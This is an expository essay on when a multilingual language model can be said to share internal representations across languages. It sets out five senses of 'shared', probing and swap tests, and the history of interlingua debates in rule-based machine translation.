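# What Evidence Should Establish That a Neural Network Has a Shared Internal Representation

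## Hidden states, multilingual models and what "shared" can mean

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that reads and writes text in many languages. Researchers who look inside such networks often conclude that they represent a sentence and its translation in the same way, in a space of meanings common to all the languages. Some call this space an interlingua, a term from machine translation. *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2025) defines it as "a universal language-neutral representation". A related claim is that separate networks arrive at the same representations even when trained separately on different data.

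If such claims are true, a researcher who has worked out in English which internal state corresponds to a threat, for example, can expect that state to mean the same thing in Swahili. Otherwise, somebody has to redo the work for every language. But "shared" can refer to at least five different properties. A network can have one of them without the rest, and it is easy to mistake good evidence for one for evidence of them all.

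### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the usual design. The model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and swaps each token for a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. A stack of layers then revises that vector. Each layer has two parts. The attention part copies information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the present one, and the feed-forward part works on each token's vector by itself. Both parts add their result to what was already there, so that for any one token, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes it,

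$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

The vector $h_\ell$ is the token's hidden state, or activation vector, at layer $\ell$. The residual stream is the running sum that every layer adds to. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the last token's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks the next token using these probabilities.

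A model completing "The men near the table" should predict "are" rather than "is", and it must do so from the hidden state at the last token, "table". So attention in some layer must have copied the information that the subject is plural from "men" to "table".

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out two consequences of this adding. First, whatever a layer writes into the stream stays there until another layer cancels it, so a hidden state may well carry things that no later layer reads. Second, the coordinates of the stream are arbitrary. If every vector in it is rotated, and all the matrices that read from it or write to it are rotated to match, the model behaves exactly as before. The fifth number in a hidden state therefore has no special meaning, and information has to be identified by its direction in the space, relative to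 the weights that read it. Neurons, the units inside the feed-forward part, are a partial exception. The network applies a nonlinear function to each of them separately, so they can't be freely rotated, and Ferrando and colleagues consider them more likely to be individually meaningful.

Developers do not usually give a language model a separate part for each language. Its vocabulary contains pieces of words from many languages, its training text mixes them, and its task is always to predict the next token. Some models are multilingual by design and others more or less by accident. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) studies both kinds. It includes mGPT and tiny-aya-base, which were designed to cover 61 and more than 70 languages respectively, and two Llama 3.2 models, which learned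 from generic web text but can still handle multiple languages.

Next-token prediction includes no reward for giving a sentence and its translation the same hidden state, but some developers add one. *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser, 2024) surveys dozens of methods for making the representations of translations more similar, mostly in encoder models, which produce vectors for other programs to use rather than text. In an ordinary generative model, any such similarity has to arise because it helps with prediction. The model has one set of weights and a limited number of dimensions, so there is some reason to expect it to reuse representations across languages, but nothing in the design guarantees this.

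### The claim, for one pair of sentences

Here is a sentence in English and in Italian, close to the materials that Boguraev and colleagues use:

- The men near the table are tired.
- Gli uomini vicino al tavolo sono stanchi.

These are parallel sentences, or translations of each other. The claim is that at some layer, the model's hidden states for the two sentences match in everything related to meaning (that there is more than one man, that they are near a table, that they are tired) and differ, if at all, only in what relates to wording.

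Wilie and colleagues express this as a formula. If $f_\ell(x)$ is the hidden state that a model computes for input $x$ in language $\ell$, the alignment of two languages is the average of $\phi(f_\ell(x), f_{\ell'}(x'))$ over many pairs of parallel inputs, where $\phi$ measures similarity. They also allow for partial sharing, in which many languages occupy a common core region and the rest lie in fragmented regions outside it. The choice of $\phi$ determines what kind of sharing the formula measures.

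The two sentences also differ in the number and order of their tokens, so their hidden states can't be paired one to one. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, average the hidden states over all the tokens of each sentence and compare the averages. Boguraev and colleagues instead match grammatical positions, such as the subject or the phrase after it, pooling the hidden states when a position spans several tokens. Averaging suits questions about whole sentences, while matching positions lets a researcher follow a single property, such as the subject's grammatical number, from one position to the next.

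### Features and sparse autoencoders

Referring to the part of a hidden state that "concerns the meaning" requires a way to divide the hidden state into parts. The usual unit is the feature, but Ferrando and colleagues concede that the field has no agreed definition of it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several things called features, including directions in activation space, elements of a learned dictionary, and nodes in a diagram of the model's computation.

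Most of these uses depend on the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises it as a sum. If a hidden state $h$ encodes the concepts $C_1$ to $C_n$, each concept has its own vector $c_i$, and $h = c_1 + \dots + c_n$. For the men near the table, one of these vectors might represent a plural subject. We can detect it by computing $w \cdot h$, where $w$ is the vector's direction. The product should be high for plural subjects and low for singular ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

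A model probably has to represent more concepts than its hidden states have dimensions. It can still do this, with some interference, if the concepts' directions are nearly perpendicular and only a few concepts are present at a time. This is called superposition, and it makes the directions hard to find by inspection.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the hidden states of the first in order to find them. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) gives the standard form:

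$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder turns the hidden state $h$ into a much longer list $z$, in which nearly every entry is zero. The decoder then rebuilds $h$ by multiplying each entry $z_i$ by a fixed direction, the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adding up the results. In the version that Ferrando and colleagues describe, training minimises $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert z\rVert_1$, the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the entries, which pushes most of them to zero. The number $\alpha$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. If training works well, the hidden state of a sentence becomes a sum of a few directions. A researcher can then label a direction by looking at the texts on which it is active. If they all have plural subjects, for example, the label would be "plural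 subject".

That last step is an interpretation. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses "feature" for a concept that the model itself uses, and "latent" for the direction that the SAE has learned. Most papers don't make this distinction and use "feature" for a direction in activation space, or a unit of an SAE's dictionary, that someone takes to stand for one property. This usage is too common to avoid, but when one SAE unit is active on both English and Italian plurals, that is first of all a fact about the SAE.

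### Five things "shared" can mean

Let $u_i$ be the hidden state for the $i$-th English sentence in a collection, and $v_i$ the hidden state for its Italian translation, at the same layer of the same network. Someone who calls the representation shared may mean any of these:

1. The network uses the same components for both languages. A component is a layer, an attention head (one of several units that work side by side in the attention part) or a neuron, and the network uses it for a language if its output in that language would suffer without it.
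2. The geometry is the same up to a rotation. Some rotation $Q$ and some shift $b$ give $v_i \approx Q u_i + b$ for every pair. In other words, any two English sentences lie about as far apart as their two translations do.
3. The same directions carry the same properties. If a researcher finds, from English sentences alone, a direction $w$ along which plural subjects score higher than singular ones, plural subjects score higher along $w$ in Italian as well.
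4. Values are interchangeable in use. If a researcher takes the part of an Italian hidden state that carries the number of the subject and puts it in place of its English counterpart, the rest of the network goes on as if the English sentence had supplied it.
5. The representation is language-neutral. In the strict sense, nobody can recover from it which language the sentence was in.

Surprisingly few of these entail one another.

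A model can use the same components for two languages without sharing a representation in any of the other senses. Every layer of a transformer runs on every token in every language, so sharing layers is trivial. Sharing smaller components, such as attention heads, is only slightly informative. According to Elhage and colleagues, a typical attention head works in a space of 64 or 128 dimensions. That is enough for one head to move the grammatical number of an English subject along one direction and that of an Italian subject along another.

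Two languages' representations can have the same geometry without using the same directions. A rotation preserves all distances, but it can turn the English direction for "plural" into one at right angles to it. Doshi and colleagues' central distinction is between similarity, which depends on shape, and alignment, which depends on coordinates. A score that ignores rotations therefore cannot detect alignment. Sharing a direction doesn't imply sharing a geometry either, since English and Italian might agree on the direction for plural subjects and arrange everything else differently.

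Two older terms, weak and strong alignment, fall between these two ideas. Hämmerl and colleagues call alignment weak when the nearest Italian neighbour of an English item is its translation, and strong when the translation is also nearer than any other English item. *Multilingual Transformer Encoders* (2022) gives the example of "fast" and its French translation "rapide". Under weak alignment, "fast" is closer to "rapide" than "slow" and "cucumber" are, but the French words for slow and cucumber may be closer to "rapide" than "fast" is. Under strong alignment, "fast" is closer than those French words too. Both notions compare whole vectors in one coordinate system, so a rotated copy can fail them. They are also crude, because a translation can be the nearest neighbour on account of its topic while the direction for "plural" differs, and two languages can share that direction while the rest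 of their hidden states are far apart. Hämmerl and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that transfer between languages needs only some projection of the hidden state in which the task outweighs the language.

Interchangeability asks for more than a common direction. For a single direction $w$ of length one, the swap replaces $u$ with

$$u + (w\cdot v - w\cdot u)\,w$$

and leaves everything perpendicular to $w$ alone. Two things should then happen. If the Italian subject has the same number as the English one, the output should stay as it was. If it has the other number, the output should change from "are" to "is", or back. Without the second requirement, a direction that does nothing at all would pass.

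Boguraev and colleagues run a similar, but not identical, experiment. They find a direction in one language and use it to swap values between two sentences of another language. Success means that one direction controls agreement in both languages, which is much stronger evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't show that a value can be moved from one language to the other. Suppose English singulars sit at −5 and plurals at +5 along this direction, and later layers use 0 as the threshold between them, while Italian singulars sit at +15 and plurals at +25, with a threshold of 20. Swaps within Italian would work, but an Italian singular put into an English sentence would come out as plural.

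If swapping values between languages works along a single direction, that direction must carry the property in both languages. The same does not follow for a larger part of the hidden state, which may contain a separate code for each language, with later layers able to use either. In the extreme case, the researcher swaps the whole hidden state at every token, and the network just processes the Italian sentence. If the expected answer is the same in both languages, such as a digit, the swap will appear to work even if the network shares nothing between them. A claim that a representation is shared should therefore specify how much of the hidden state the researcher swapped.

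Taken literally, language-neutrality entails none of the other four properties, although Hämmerl and colleagues rank it as stricter than strong alignment. A network that turned every sentence into the same vector would be perfectly neutral. So would one that gave the Italian for "cat" the vector of the English "dog" and the Italian for "dog" the vector of the English "cat", since the two languages would still fill the same positions. The ranking holds if the language must also be unrecoverable for someone who knows what the sentence means. Then $u_i$ and $v_i$ coincide, so the geometry is the same without any rotation, any direction that carries a property carries it in both languages, and exchanging the two vectors changes nothing. This still leaves open whether the network does anything with that vector.

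The entailment also fails in the other direction. If English plurals have the value +5 and Italian plurals +4, and the later layers use a threshold of 0 for both, the values are interchangeable even though each one identifies the language.

If a model answers in the language of its input, its entire hidden state cannot be strictly language-neutral. Everything the model computes after a given layer depends only on the hidden states at that layer. If those were identical at every token for the English and Italian sentences, the continuations would be identical too, and the model could not write "are" in one and "sono" in the other. So anyone claiming neutrality has to mean only part of the hidden state and should be able to identify that part.

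All five senses concern one network, and most of them lose their plain meaning when applied across separately trained networks. The coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary, so a model and a rotated copy of it can behave identically without having a single direction in common. Only the sense of shared geometry carries over unchanged. To claim common directions or interchangeable values, researchers first have to fit a map from one space to the other, as *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) does with a rotation between monolingual models. The claim is then about the map as well as the two networks, and a flexible enough map can produce much of the apparent match by itself. Within one network, the same weights process the English and Italian hidden states, so it matters whether "plural" lies on one direction or two.

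### When a state counts as a representation

So far "representation" has meant little more than "hidden state", as is common in machine learning. Ferrando and colleagues, for example, say they use "representations" and "activations" interchangeably. In this sense, a shared representation is just a pair of similar vectors. But people who say that a model represents the same meaning in two languages also mean that the state is about something, and that this helps explain what the model does.

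In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Harding (2023) proposes three conditions for that richer sense. The conditions apply to a pattern of activations, the set of hidden states a system produces over all inputs of some task.

The pattern must carry information about the property. Harding tests this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from the hidden states. The probe must succeed on inputs it did not see in training. Its average cross-entropy loss on those inputs is an upper bound on how uncertain the property remains once the hidden state is known, so a low loss means that the hidden states carry a good deal of information about the property.

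The system must use that information for the task. Harding's example is the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us", where a model should prefer "waves" to "wave". To show that the model uses the nouns' grammatical number, an experimenter removes that information from the hidden state and checks that the preference disappears. Some of the information may survive in a form that the chosen probe misses but the later layers can read, so after the removal, no probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers should be able to recover it. The removal may also damage what the hidden state carries about the sentence's grammar, which would make the preference disappear even if the model did not use number. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give about the same answers as before.

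The state must also be able to misrepresent the property. An error in the early layers may make the hidden state for "The man with the children" represent the subject as plural, so that the model outputs "wave" instead of "waves". Harding includes this condition because people who use representations to explain models want to explain failures as well as successes.

Harding offers the three conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a definition, and not everyone accepts all of them. *Representation in large language models* (2025) has a nearly identical condition on information and a similar one on use, but drops the condition on misrepresentation on the ground that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. That may be right as philosophy, but the condition is still useful for claims about sharing because it suggests an experiment. If a model has one representation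 of number for English and Italian, deliberately setting it to a wrong value should cause the corresponding mistake in either language.

Misrepresentation also raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem, after Jerry Fodor's treatment of it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) illustrates it with a state that normally responds to dogs but also responds to a horse in poor light. The problem is to explain why the state represents "a dog" and is sometimes wrong, rather than "a dog, or a horse in poor light" and is always right. The same problem arises for a unit that is active on both English and Italian plurals. It may represent "plural", or "plural in English or plural in Italian", and no list of the sentences that activate it will settle which. According to the same paper, part of the answer lies in how downstream systems use the state. If later layers use the unit's activity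 in the same way whatever the language, "plural" is the better description. If they use it in unrelated ways depending on the language, there is a case for the longer description.

### Three imagined networks

Tests of sharing are easier to judge on networks whose inner workings are already known, and the simplest way to get such networks is to invent them. Three invented networks are enough to show most of the ways a test can mislead. The table shows whether each network counts as shared in each of the five senses of "shared". The verdicts for Network B cover its middle layers, excluding a tag that names the output language, and those for Network C cover only the block that both languages have in common.

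| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same components | no | yes | not for the output |
| Same geometry | yes | yes | yes |
| Same directions | no | yes | yes |
| Interchangeable values | no | yes | no |
| Source language unrecoverable | no | yes | yes |

Network A computes each language in its own block of units. If $m$ is a vector for the meaning of a sentence, the hidden state is $(m, 0)$ when the sentence is in English and $(0, Rm)$ when it is in Italian, where $R$ is a fixed rotation. Every neuron that reads the English block with weights $a$ has a counterpart that reads the Italian block with weights $Ra$. Since $(Ra)\cdot(Rm) = a\cdot m$, the two neurons compute the same output for a sentence and its translation. Distances between sentences are the same in both languages, although no neuron is used for both. A direction found from English alone has the form $(w,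 0)$, so its dot product with the hidden state of any Italian sentence is zero.

However, a probe trained on both languages can find the direction $(w, Rw)$, which picks out plural subjects in both, even though no part of the network uses it. The definition of shared directions above therefore requires the probe to be trained on English sentences alone.

The design is somewhat plausible, since Doshi and colleagues use a similar one in a theoretical network for two artificial languages whose grammars share their upper rules but not their lower ones. For simplicity, they give the two languages separate, perpendicular blocks, even for the levels of grammar they share.

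Network B translates every input into English, which serves as what translators call a pivot language. Its early layers translate the Italian sentence into English, its middle layers process the result exactly as they would an English input, and its last layers use the output-language tag to translate out of English. In the middle layers this network is shared in all five senses, including the strict form of neutrality, because apart from the tag nothing shows that the input was Italian. But nobody would call it neutral between languages, since it loses distinctions that English doesn't make. "Sei stanco", said to one man, and "siete stanchi", said to several people, both become "you are tired", so the number of people is lost. Being unable to recover the source language from a representation is therefore not enough to make that representation an interlingua.

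Network C, like Network A, keeps English and Italian in separate blocks and computes its output from those. It also has a third, common block, which contains the same vector for a sentence and for its translation. Early layers might produce such a block as a by-product, and it would stay in a residual stream because nothing cancels it. The common block carries information in Harding's sense, but no later layer reads it. Ferrando and colleagues warn that an accurate probe is no evidence that the model relies on what the probe finds, and *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) repeats the warning for multilingual models. In Network C, a probe trained on the common block's vectors for English sentences works on those for Italian sentences without refitting, and every similarity score between the two sets is perfect. Replacing an English value in this block with the matching Italian one doesn't change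 the output, but neither does replacing it with the opposite value or with noise.

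## The interlingua in rule-based translation and how it was to be recognised

The people who wrote rule-based translation systems tried to build an interlingua, a single representation of meaning that serves every language. Researchers now look for the same thing in neural networks. The grammars and dictionaries were written by hand, so their writers could read every part of the result, but they still could not agree on which systems contained an interlingua. Most of their reasons for disagreeing apply equally to hidden states.

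### Three designs and a triangle

Hutchins (1995), in *Machine Translation*, divides translation systems into three basic types. A direct system translates one particular language into one other, such as Russian into English. It consists of a large bilingual dictionary and a single program, which analyses the Russian only as far as the English output requires.

A transfer system works in three stages. An analysis module turns the source sentence into an abstract structure specific to the source language. A transfer module, written for that pair of languages, converts this into a structure for the target language, and a generation module turns the second structure into text. For "The men near the table are tired", the analysis might yield the adjective "tired" with the plural noun "man" as its subject. The transfer module would look up both words in an English–Italian dictionary, and the Italian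 generator would produce the masculine plural form of the adjective, "stanchi".

An interlingual system translates in only two stages. Analysis turns the English sentence into the interlingua, and generation turns the interlingua into Italian. The English analysis module is the same whether the output will be in Italian or in Swahili, so it must resolve every ambiguity that could matter to any target language. This makes it harder to write than the analysis module of a transfer system, which can leave some ambiguities unresolved. Nirenburg and Goodman, in *Treatment of Meaning in MT Systems* (1990), discuss the sentence "I saw a man on the hill with a telescope", in which the telescope may belong to the speaker or to the man. In some languages, a translator can keep the phrases in the same order and let the reader decide. A translator into Russian must choose, because the prepositions and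 case endings depend on which reading is meant.

Textbooks draw the three designs as a triangle, with the source text at the bottom left, the target text at the bottom right and the interlingua at the top. Height stands for depth of analysis. Direct translation runs along the base. Transfer systems go part of the way up the left side, cross over and come down on the right, and interlingual systems go all the way up. Voss and Dorr, in *Defining the Lexical Component in Interlinguas* (1995), point out that this picture assumes the interlingua sits at one fixed depth, beyond which there is no further analysis. Nirenburg and Goodman call such diagrams a kind of "visual slogan". The triangle also doesn't specify what is at the top, so the imagined Network B, which translates everything into English first, fits it too.

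In *What Is an Interlingua and What Information Should It Contain?*, Helmreich (1996) cites the traditional criterion from a textbook by Hutchins and Somers in order to attack it. Under this criterion, an interlingua is neutral between two or more languages, so that in principle nobody can determine the source language of an utterance from its representation. This is language-neutrality in the strict sense. The paper was one of a set of short position papers for a workshop in Montreal, and several other contributors, including Yorick Wilks, John White, David Farwell and Lori Levin, took up the same question.

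### The economy argument

The main practical reason for wanting an interlingua was to save work. According to Hutchins, translating among $n$ languages takes $n(n-1)$ separate direct systems, but only $2n$ programs with an interlingua, one for analysis and one for generation in each language. A transfer system needs those $2n$ programs plus a transfer module for every ordered pair of languages. For twelve languages, that means 132 direct systems, 24 programs with an interlingua, or 24 programs and 132 modules with transfer.

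| | Analysis and generation modules | Transfer modules | New modules for a thirteenth language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlingua | 24 | 0 | 2 |
| Transfer | 24 | 12 × 11 = 132 | 2 + 24 = 26 |

With only three languages, an interlingua has no advantage over direct translation, since it takes six programs to do the work of six direct systems. With more languages, it saves work only if the person writing the Korean modules can ignore the other eleven languages. Hutchins adds that the interlingua itself becomes much more complex, which the formula leaves out.

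The interlingua doesn't have to be neutral for this arithmetic to work. If English takes its place, eleven programs into English and eleven out of it connect the same twelve languages. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the first full-time researcher in machine translation, objected early on that using a natural language this way would double the work, since two translations replace one; Wilks recalls the objection with approval. It is right for a single pair of languages, but with twelve languages, 22 programs are still far fewer than 132. Richens (1958), an early advocate of a formal interlingua, raised the stronger objection that English is a poor link between two languages that can both leave something unspecified when English cannot. Japanese and Chinese nouns, for example, usually don't indicate number. Translating from one to the other through English requires a choice between "book" and "books",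 although neither the original nor the final text needs to specify number.

### What designers put at the top

KBMT-89, the system that Nirenburg and Goodman helped build at Carnegie Mellon University, represented a text as a hierarchy of clause-sized units, joined by relations from a fixed list and marked with the speaker's attitudes. Some elements of this "interlingua text" were instances of concepts in a hand-built model of the subject matter, and others were values of semantic and pragmatic properties. The software could not produce a complete interlingua text by itself, so a person filled in the rest through an interactive program called the augmentor.

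Rosetta used an intermediate language of semantic representations, which its designers defined for a specific set of languages. They did not develop the analysis and generation modules for each language independently of the others. Jan Landsbergen, who described the project in 1989, therefore called it interlingual in architecture but not in the strict sense. Nirenburg and Goodman thought this too modest and proposed a looser standard, under which a system is interlingual if it analyses meaning and contains no direct correspondences between elements of the source and target languages. They complained that critics expected an interlingua to cover all meanings in all languages, but counted a transfer system as a success if it could handle one pair of languages in one subject area.

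The Dutch system DLT used Esperanto as its interlingua. Wilks treats Esperanto as a natural language for these purposes, so Bar-Hillel's complaint applies to it. He also mentions reports of systems that used Aymara, a South American language that supposedly has no ambiguous words.

Systems that shared only part of their representation across languages were hard to classify. CETA, built in Grenoble, had a "pivot language" whose syntax was common to all its languages, but whose vocabulary came from whichever two languages the system was translating between. Its designers eventually judged it a failure, and the developers of METAL, a transfer system, cited that failure as evidence against interlinguas. Nirenburg and Goodman agree that CETA failed but reply that it was interlingual only in name, so its failure counts against transfer systems instead.

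Of the old systems, SYSTRAN is the closest to a neural network. Its early versions stored the analysis of a sentence in complex codes that were largely arbitrary from a linguist's point of view, and they did this for more than one source language. Wilks observes that these codes had some claim to be an interlingua, if an interlingua can be any notation at all. He rejects the claim because SYSTRAN's power came largely from its bilingual dictionaries, and a bilingual dictionary is by definition a transfer device for one pair of languages. By this standard Wilks disqualifies his own English–French system of the early 1970s and can name only one probable interlingual system, Roger Schank's MARGIE of about 1972, which did some translation from English into German without such a dictionary. His argument depends on the parts of the system that turn the codes into words, not on whether anybody can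 read the codes, so the same approach could be used on a neural network's unreadable hidden state.

### Traces of the source

Helmreich's argument against the strict criterion starts from another of Bar-Hillel's claims, made in 1960, that any piece of knowledge may turn out to be necessary for resolving an ambiguity in a text. People usually cited this claim as a reason to give interlingual systems a lot of knowledge about the world. Helmreich argues that the necessary knowledge may also include the identity of the source language and the exact wording of the source text, but a generator that receives only a strictly neutral representation has neither.

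The example is a comic strip that a local newspaper printed only in Spanish. In a park full of playground equipment, somebody asks why the chicken crossed the park, and the answer is "to get to the other slide". The Spanish word for "slide" is "tobogán", so the exchange is merely odd unless the reader guesses that there was an English original and notices that "slide" rhymes with "side". The translator therefore needs a fact about the sound of two English words, and anyone who found that fact in the representation could tell that English was involved. (The fact reveals the language of the original strip, not of the Spanish text being translated, but the difficulty for a neutral representation is the same.) Helmreich thinks the interlingua could not record such facts in a neutral format, because there is no limit to the aspects of a text that might matter, including its spelling, word forms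 and syntax. He proposes to define an interlingua by its content instead, as a representation that makes the author's intention explicit, even if it contains traces of the source.

Nirenburg and Goodman had already excluded jokes by writing that machine translation deals with expository texts, in which artistic considerations don't play an important role and the form of the original is not worth preserving. When form does carry meaning, as with the stressed "any" in "I do not want to see *any* of them", the interlingua should represent the emphasis, and the target language should express it in its own way. This seems a fair answer for equipment manuals, but it also means that an interlingua is neutral only relative to a kind of text. Testing a representation only on news reports and manuals therefore won't show whether it can handle a pun.

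Levin describes the same disagreement in C-STAR, a group of laboratories that was then designing an interlingua for a speech translation system for scheduling meetings. Some members wanted the common format to retain the phrasing of the source, because later sentences may refer back to it. "I took a bath. It was hot" is fine, while "I bathed. It was hot" is strange, because there is no noun for "it" to refer to. Levin replied that because languages differ, somebody has to relate them, either by connecting one language-specific format to another or by identifying features common to all. The amount of work is the same, but with a single independent interlingua, each grammar writer has only one system of meaning to learn. This is a good answer to the objection about effort, but it doesn't explain how to handle later sentences that depend on the source's phrasing. Levin also expected the group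 to need several interlinguas, one for each part of travel planning, when it moved beyond meetings.

Robert Belvin and colleagues at Language Systems, Inc. report that Farwell argued in 1994 for language-neutrality as the goal, rather than language-independence. They agree, and add that a representation can keep traces of the source language as long as it puts the information into a form that maps easily into any target language. Their own voice translation system kept a structure modelled on that of verbs and their arguments, because this helped it to choose verbs in the target language. This is a weaker sense of "neutral" than Hutchins and Somers's. A representation can show which language it came from and still serve every generator equally well, just as two languages' values for "plural" can be interchangeable despite slight differences.

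### How much meaning is enough

Another group of objections concerns what an interlingua must contain. White begins with one he considers easy. Tojolabal, a Mayan language, uses classifiers when counting things, somewhat as English speakers count "head" of cattle. Its phrase for two men is literally "two person-units man", and its phrase for one sky is "one slice sky", because it classes the sky with wide, thin things. If the interlingua included properties like "wide and thin" so that a generator could choose the classifier, it would have to include every property that matters to any such language, even contradictory ones. This is because the way Tojolabal treats the sky does not predict how Chinese or Navajo treats it. White therefore leaves classifiers out and lets the target language's dictionary supply them.

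White's hard case is the distinction English makes between "pig" and "pork", or "sheep" and "mutton", which Spanish and German generally don't make. To translate from Spanish into English, the system has to infer whether somebody is going to eat the animal. The clues can be anywhere in the Spanish text, so an English dictionary can't supply the answer. If the interlingua always includes this information, the system has to make a difficult inference even when translating from Spanish into German, which doesn't need it. Presumably every language has some distinction of this sort, so the interlingua would have to contain all of them. White admits he has no answer, but suggests that the generator might draft a translation first and then reason about whether its words fit.

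Evelyne Viegas, another contributor, takes a similar view of "fish", which becomes "pez" in Spanish when the fish is alive and "pescado" when it is food. English speakers do not experience the word as ambiguous, and Viegas sees no reason to give it two entries in an English dictionary. If that is right, nobody can judge whether a representation of an English sentence is complete without knowing the target languages.

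Farwell argues that even a full account of what the words mean may not be enough. In a Spanish text about office space, somebody has rented the "tercer piso" and only the "segundo piso" is left. One translator writes "third floor" and "second floor", another writes "fourth floor" and "third floor", and both may be right. In some places people call the floor at street level the ground floor and begin counting above it, while in others it is the first floor. The first translator assumes that everyone involved follows the same convention. The second assumes that the Spanish writer starts counting above the ground floor and that the English reader does not. Farwell concludes that the interlingua has to represent the participants' beliefs, and that the system may have to revise it on the way from one audience to the other. In that case no single representation is both the result of analysis and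 the input to generation, and the triangle, he says, comes to look like the bottom of a cup. A neutral description such as "three storeys above the street" would work for everybody, but the analysis module can only arrive at it by using the writer's convention, and the generator can only turn it into an ordinal number by using the reader's.

Wilks asks how fine-grained an interlingua should be. Schank's representation had about 14 primitive actions, and Eugene Charniak pointed out that it represented sweating, sneezing, dribbling and spitting all as the primitive EXPEL plus a code for liquid. A generator given only that has no basis for choosing a verb. Wilks used about 100 primitives and still relied on a bilingual dictionary for candidate words, using the representation to choose among them. A coarse code may seem language-neutral only because it omits everything on which languages differ.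 If its designers make it finer, it starts to resemble the vocabulary of a natural language, usually English.

Wilks did not think this resemblance a disaster. He saw interlinguas as reduced natural languages whose primitives acquire new senses just as words do. Schank, for instance, had to split his primitive TRANS into ATRANS, MTRANS and others. But English words in a notation do not prove that it is English, since LISP programs contain plenty of English words and nobody would say that they are written in English. A symbol's name is therefore poor evidence that the symbol is English, or that it is universal.

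### Eight sceptical claims

Six years before the Montreal workshop, Nirenburg and Goodman had ordered sceptical claims about meaning-based translation from the most sweeping to the most limited. Most of the claims are ones a sceptic could fall back on after giving up the one before.

1. Translation is impossible. The philosopher W. V. Quine had argued that translators could write manuals that disagree with one another and yet all fit everything that speakers are disposed to say, so there is no such thing as the "same meaning" for them to preserve. Nirenburg and Goodman think that Quine was mistaken, and that it is unclear how his argument would apply to machine translation anyway.
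2. Translation does not require meaning. Researchers led by Peter Brown had just proposed to translate by statistics alone. Nirenburg and Goodman object that if the English word "lead" becomes the Russian for "cable" 17 times in a text and the Russian for the metal six times, the majority can't decide the next case. The system needs the context.
3. Meaning is not definable. They treat this claim together with the second, and rely on examples in which a system without any analysis of meaning would choose the wrong words.
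4. Different languages have incompatible meanings. Shin-ya Amano had noted that a Japanese dictionary defines the word for "moustache" as a beard under the nose, where English dictionaries speak of hair on the upper lip. The reply is that dictionary definitions are no guide to the concepts of a culture, and that the interlingua would represent both words in the same way.
5. No representation of meaning can be independent of language, because it will lean towards one language and nobody can find a complete set of primitives. They concede that the languages its authors speak will influence any large representation. But a practical interlingua needs to be good only for the languages it actually connects, and easy to extend.
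6. Meaning representations lack a complete logical calculus, so nobody can prove them correct. Physics can't prove its future success either. If bilingual people judge that the meaning has survived, that is evidence.
7. Programs cannot extract the meaning from a text. Nirenburg and Goodman accept that full automation was out of reach in 1990, and point to the augmentor and to steady progress.
8. The output will be a paraphrase, not a translation. They answer that a translation is a paraphrase, only one that uses the words and grammar of another language.

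The second claim has done much better than they expected, since statistical and then neural systems went on to translate without anyone designing a representation of meaning for them. But in replying to it, they also predicted that once a statistical system takes context into account, it will "rediscover direct, transfer or interlingua models of MT". On that view, a system built without an interlingua could still learn one, and one has to look inside the system to see which of the three designs training has produced.

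The fifth reply is the most useful of the eight because it replaces an untestable ideal with a claim about a specific list of languages. But an interlingua that works for English, Italian and Spanish may work because of what those languages have in common, so its performance on them is no evidence that it would work for Korean.

### No agreed definition

When Voss and Dorr compared five interlingual approaches in 1995, they found no consensus about the level at which the interlingua should represent the meanings of words. One system, Mikrokosmos, combined many small theories of meaning, on subjects such as speech acts, time and the speaker's attitude. Another kept language-independent concepts in an ontology and recorded the fine distinctions of each language at a separate level. Of the other three, one used structures of word meaning adapted from the linguist Ray Jackendoff, one used a kind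 of syntax inside the word, and Voss and Dorr's own used a mixture of several levels. Voss and Dorr also complained that the theory of machine translation had not addressed how an interlingua should be defined or evaluated.

They doubt that a deepest level exists. A footnote gives the example of a passenger putting a ticket into the machine on a bus. In British English the passenger slots the ticket in, while the French expression amounts to invalidating it and the German one to validating it. All three describe the same event, and none gives the "real" meaning of the others.

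In his contribution to the 1996 workshop, Sergei Nirenburg wrote that one can ultimately evaluate an interlingua only by the success of the applications built on it. This test is sensible for an engineer, but it can't distinguish an interlingua from a very good set of transfer modules, since both might produce the same translations.

Many of the same people tried a different approach in the following decade. In *Interlingual Annotation of Multilingual Text Corpora* (2004), Helmreich, Farwell and colleagues describe IAMTC, a project in which human annotators would assign interlingual representations to real texts. The texts were 125 news articles in each of six languages (Arabic, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Spanish), with three independent English translations of every article, about a million words in all. Comparing the translations shows how much meaning depends on interpretation.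 For the Spanish phrase "sesgo concentrador", one translator has "concentrated bias", another "bias toward concentration" and the third "centrist slant". The team concludes that these three translations should probably have different annotations. *Interlingual annotation of multilingual text corpora and FrameNet*, which describes the same project, says that, as a rule, no translation conveys exactly the same information as the original.

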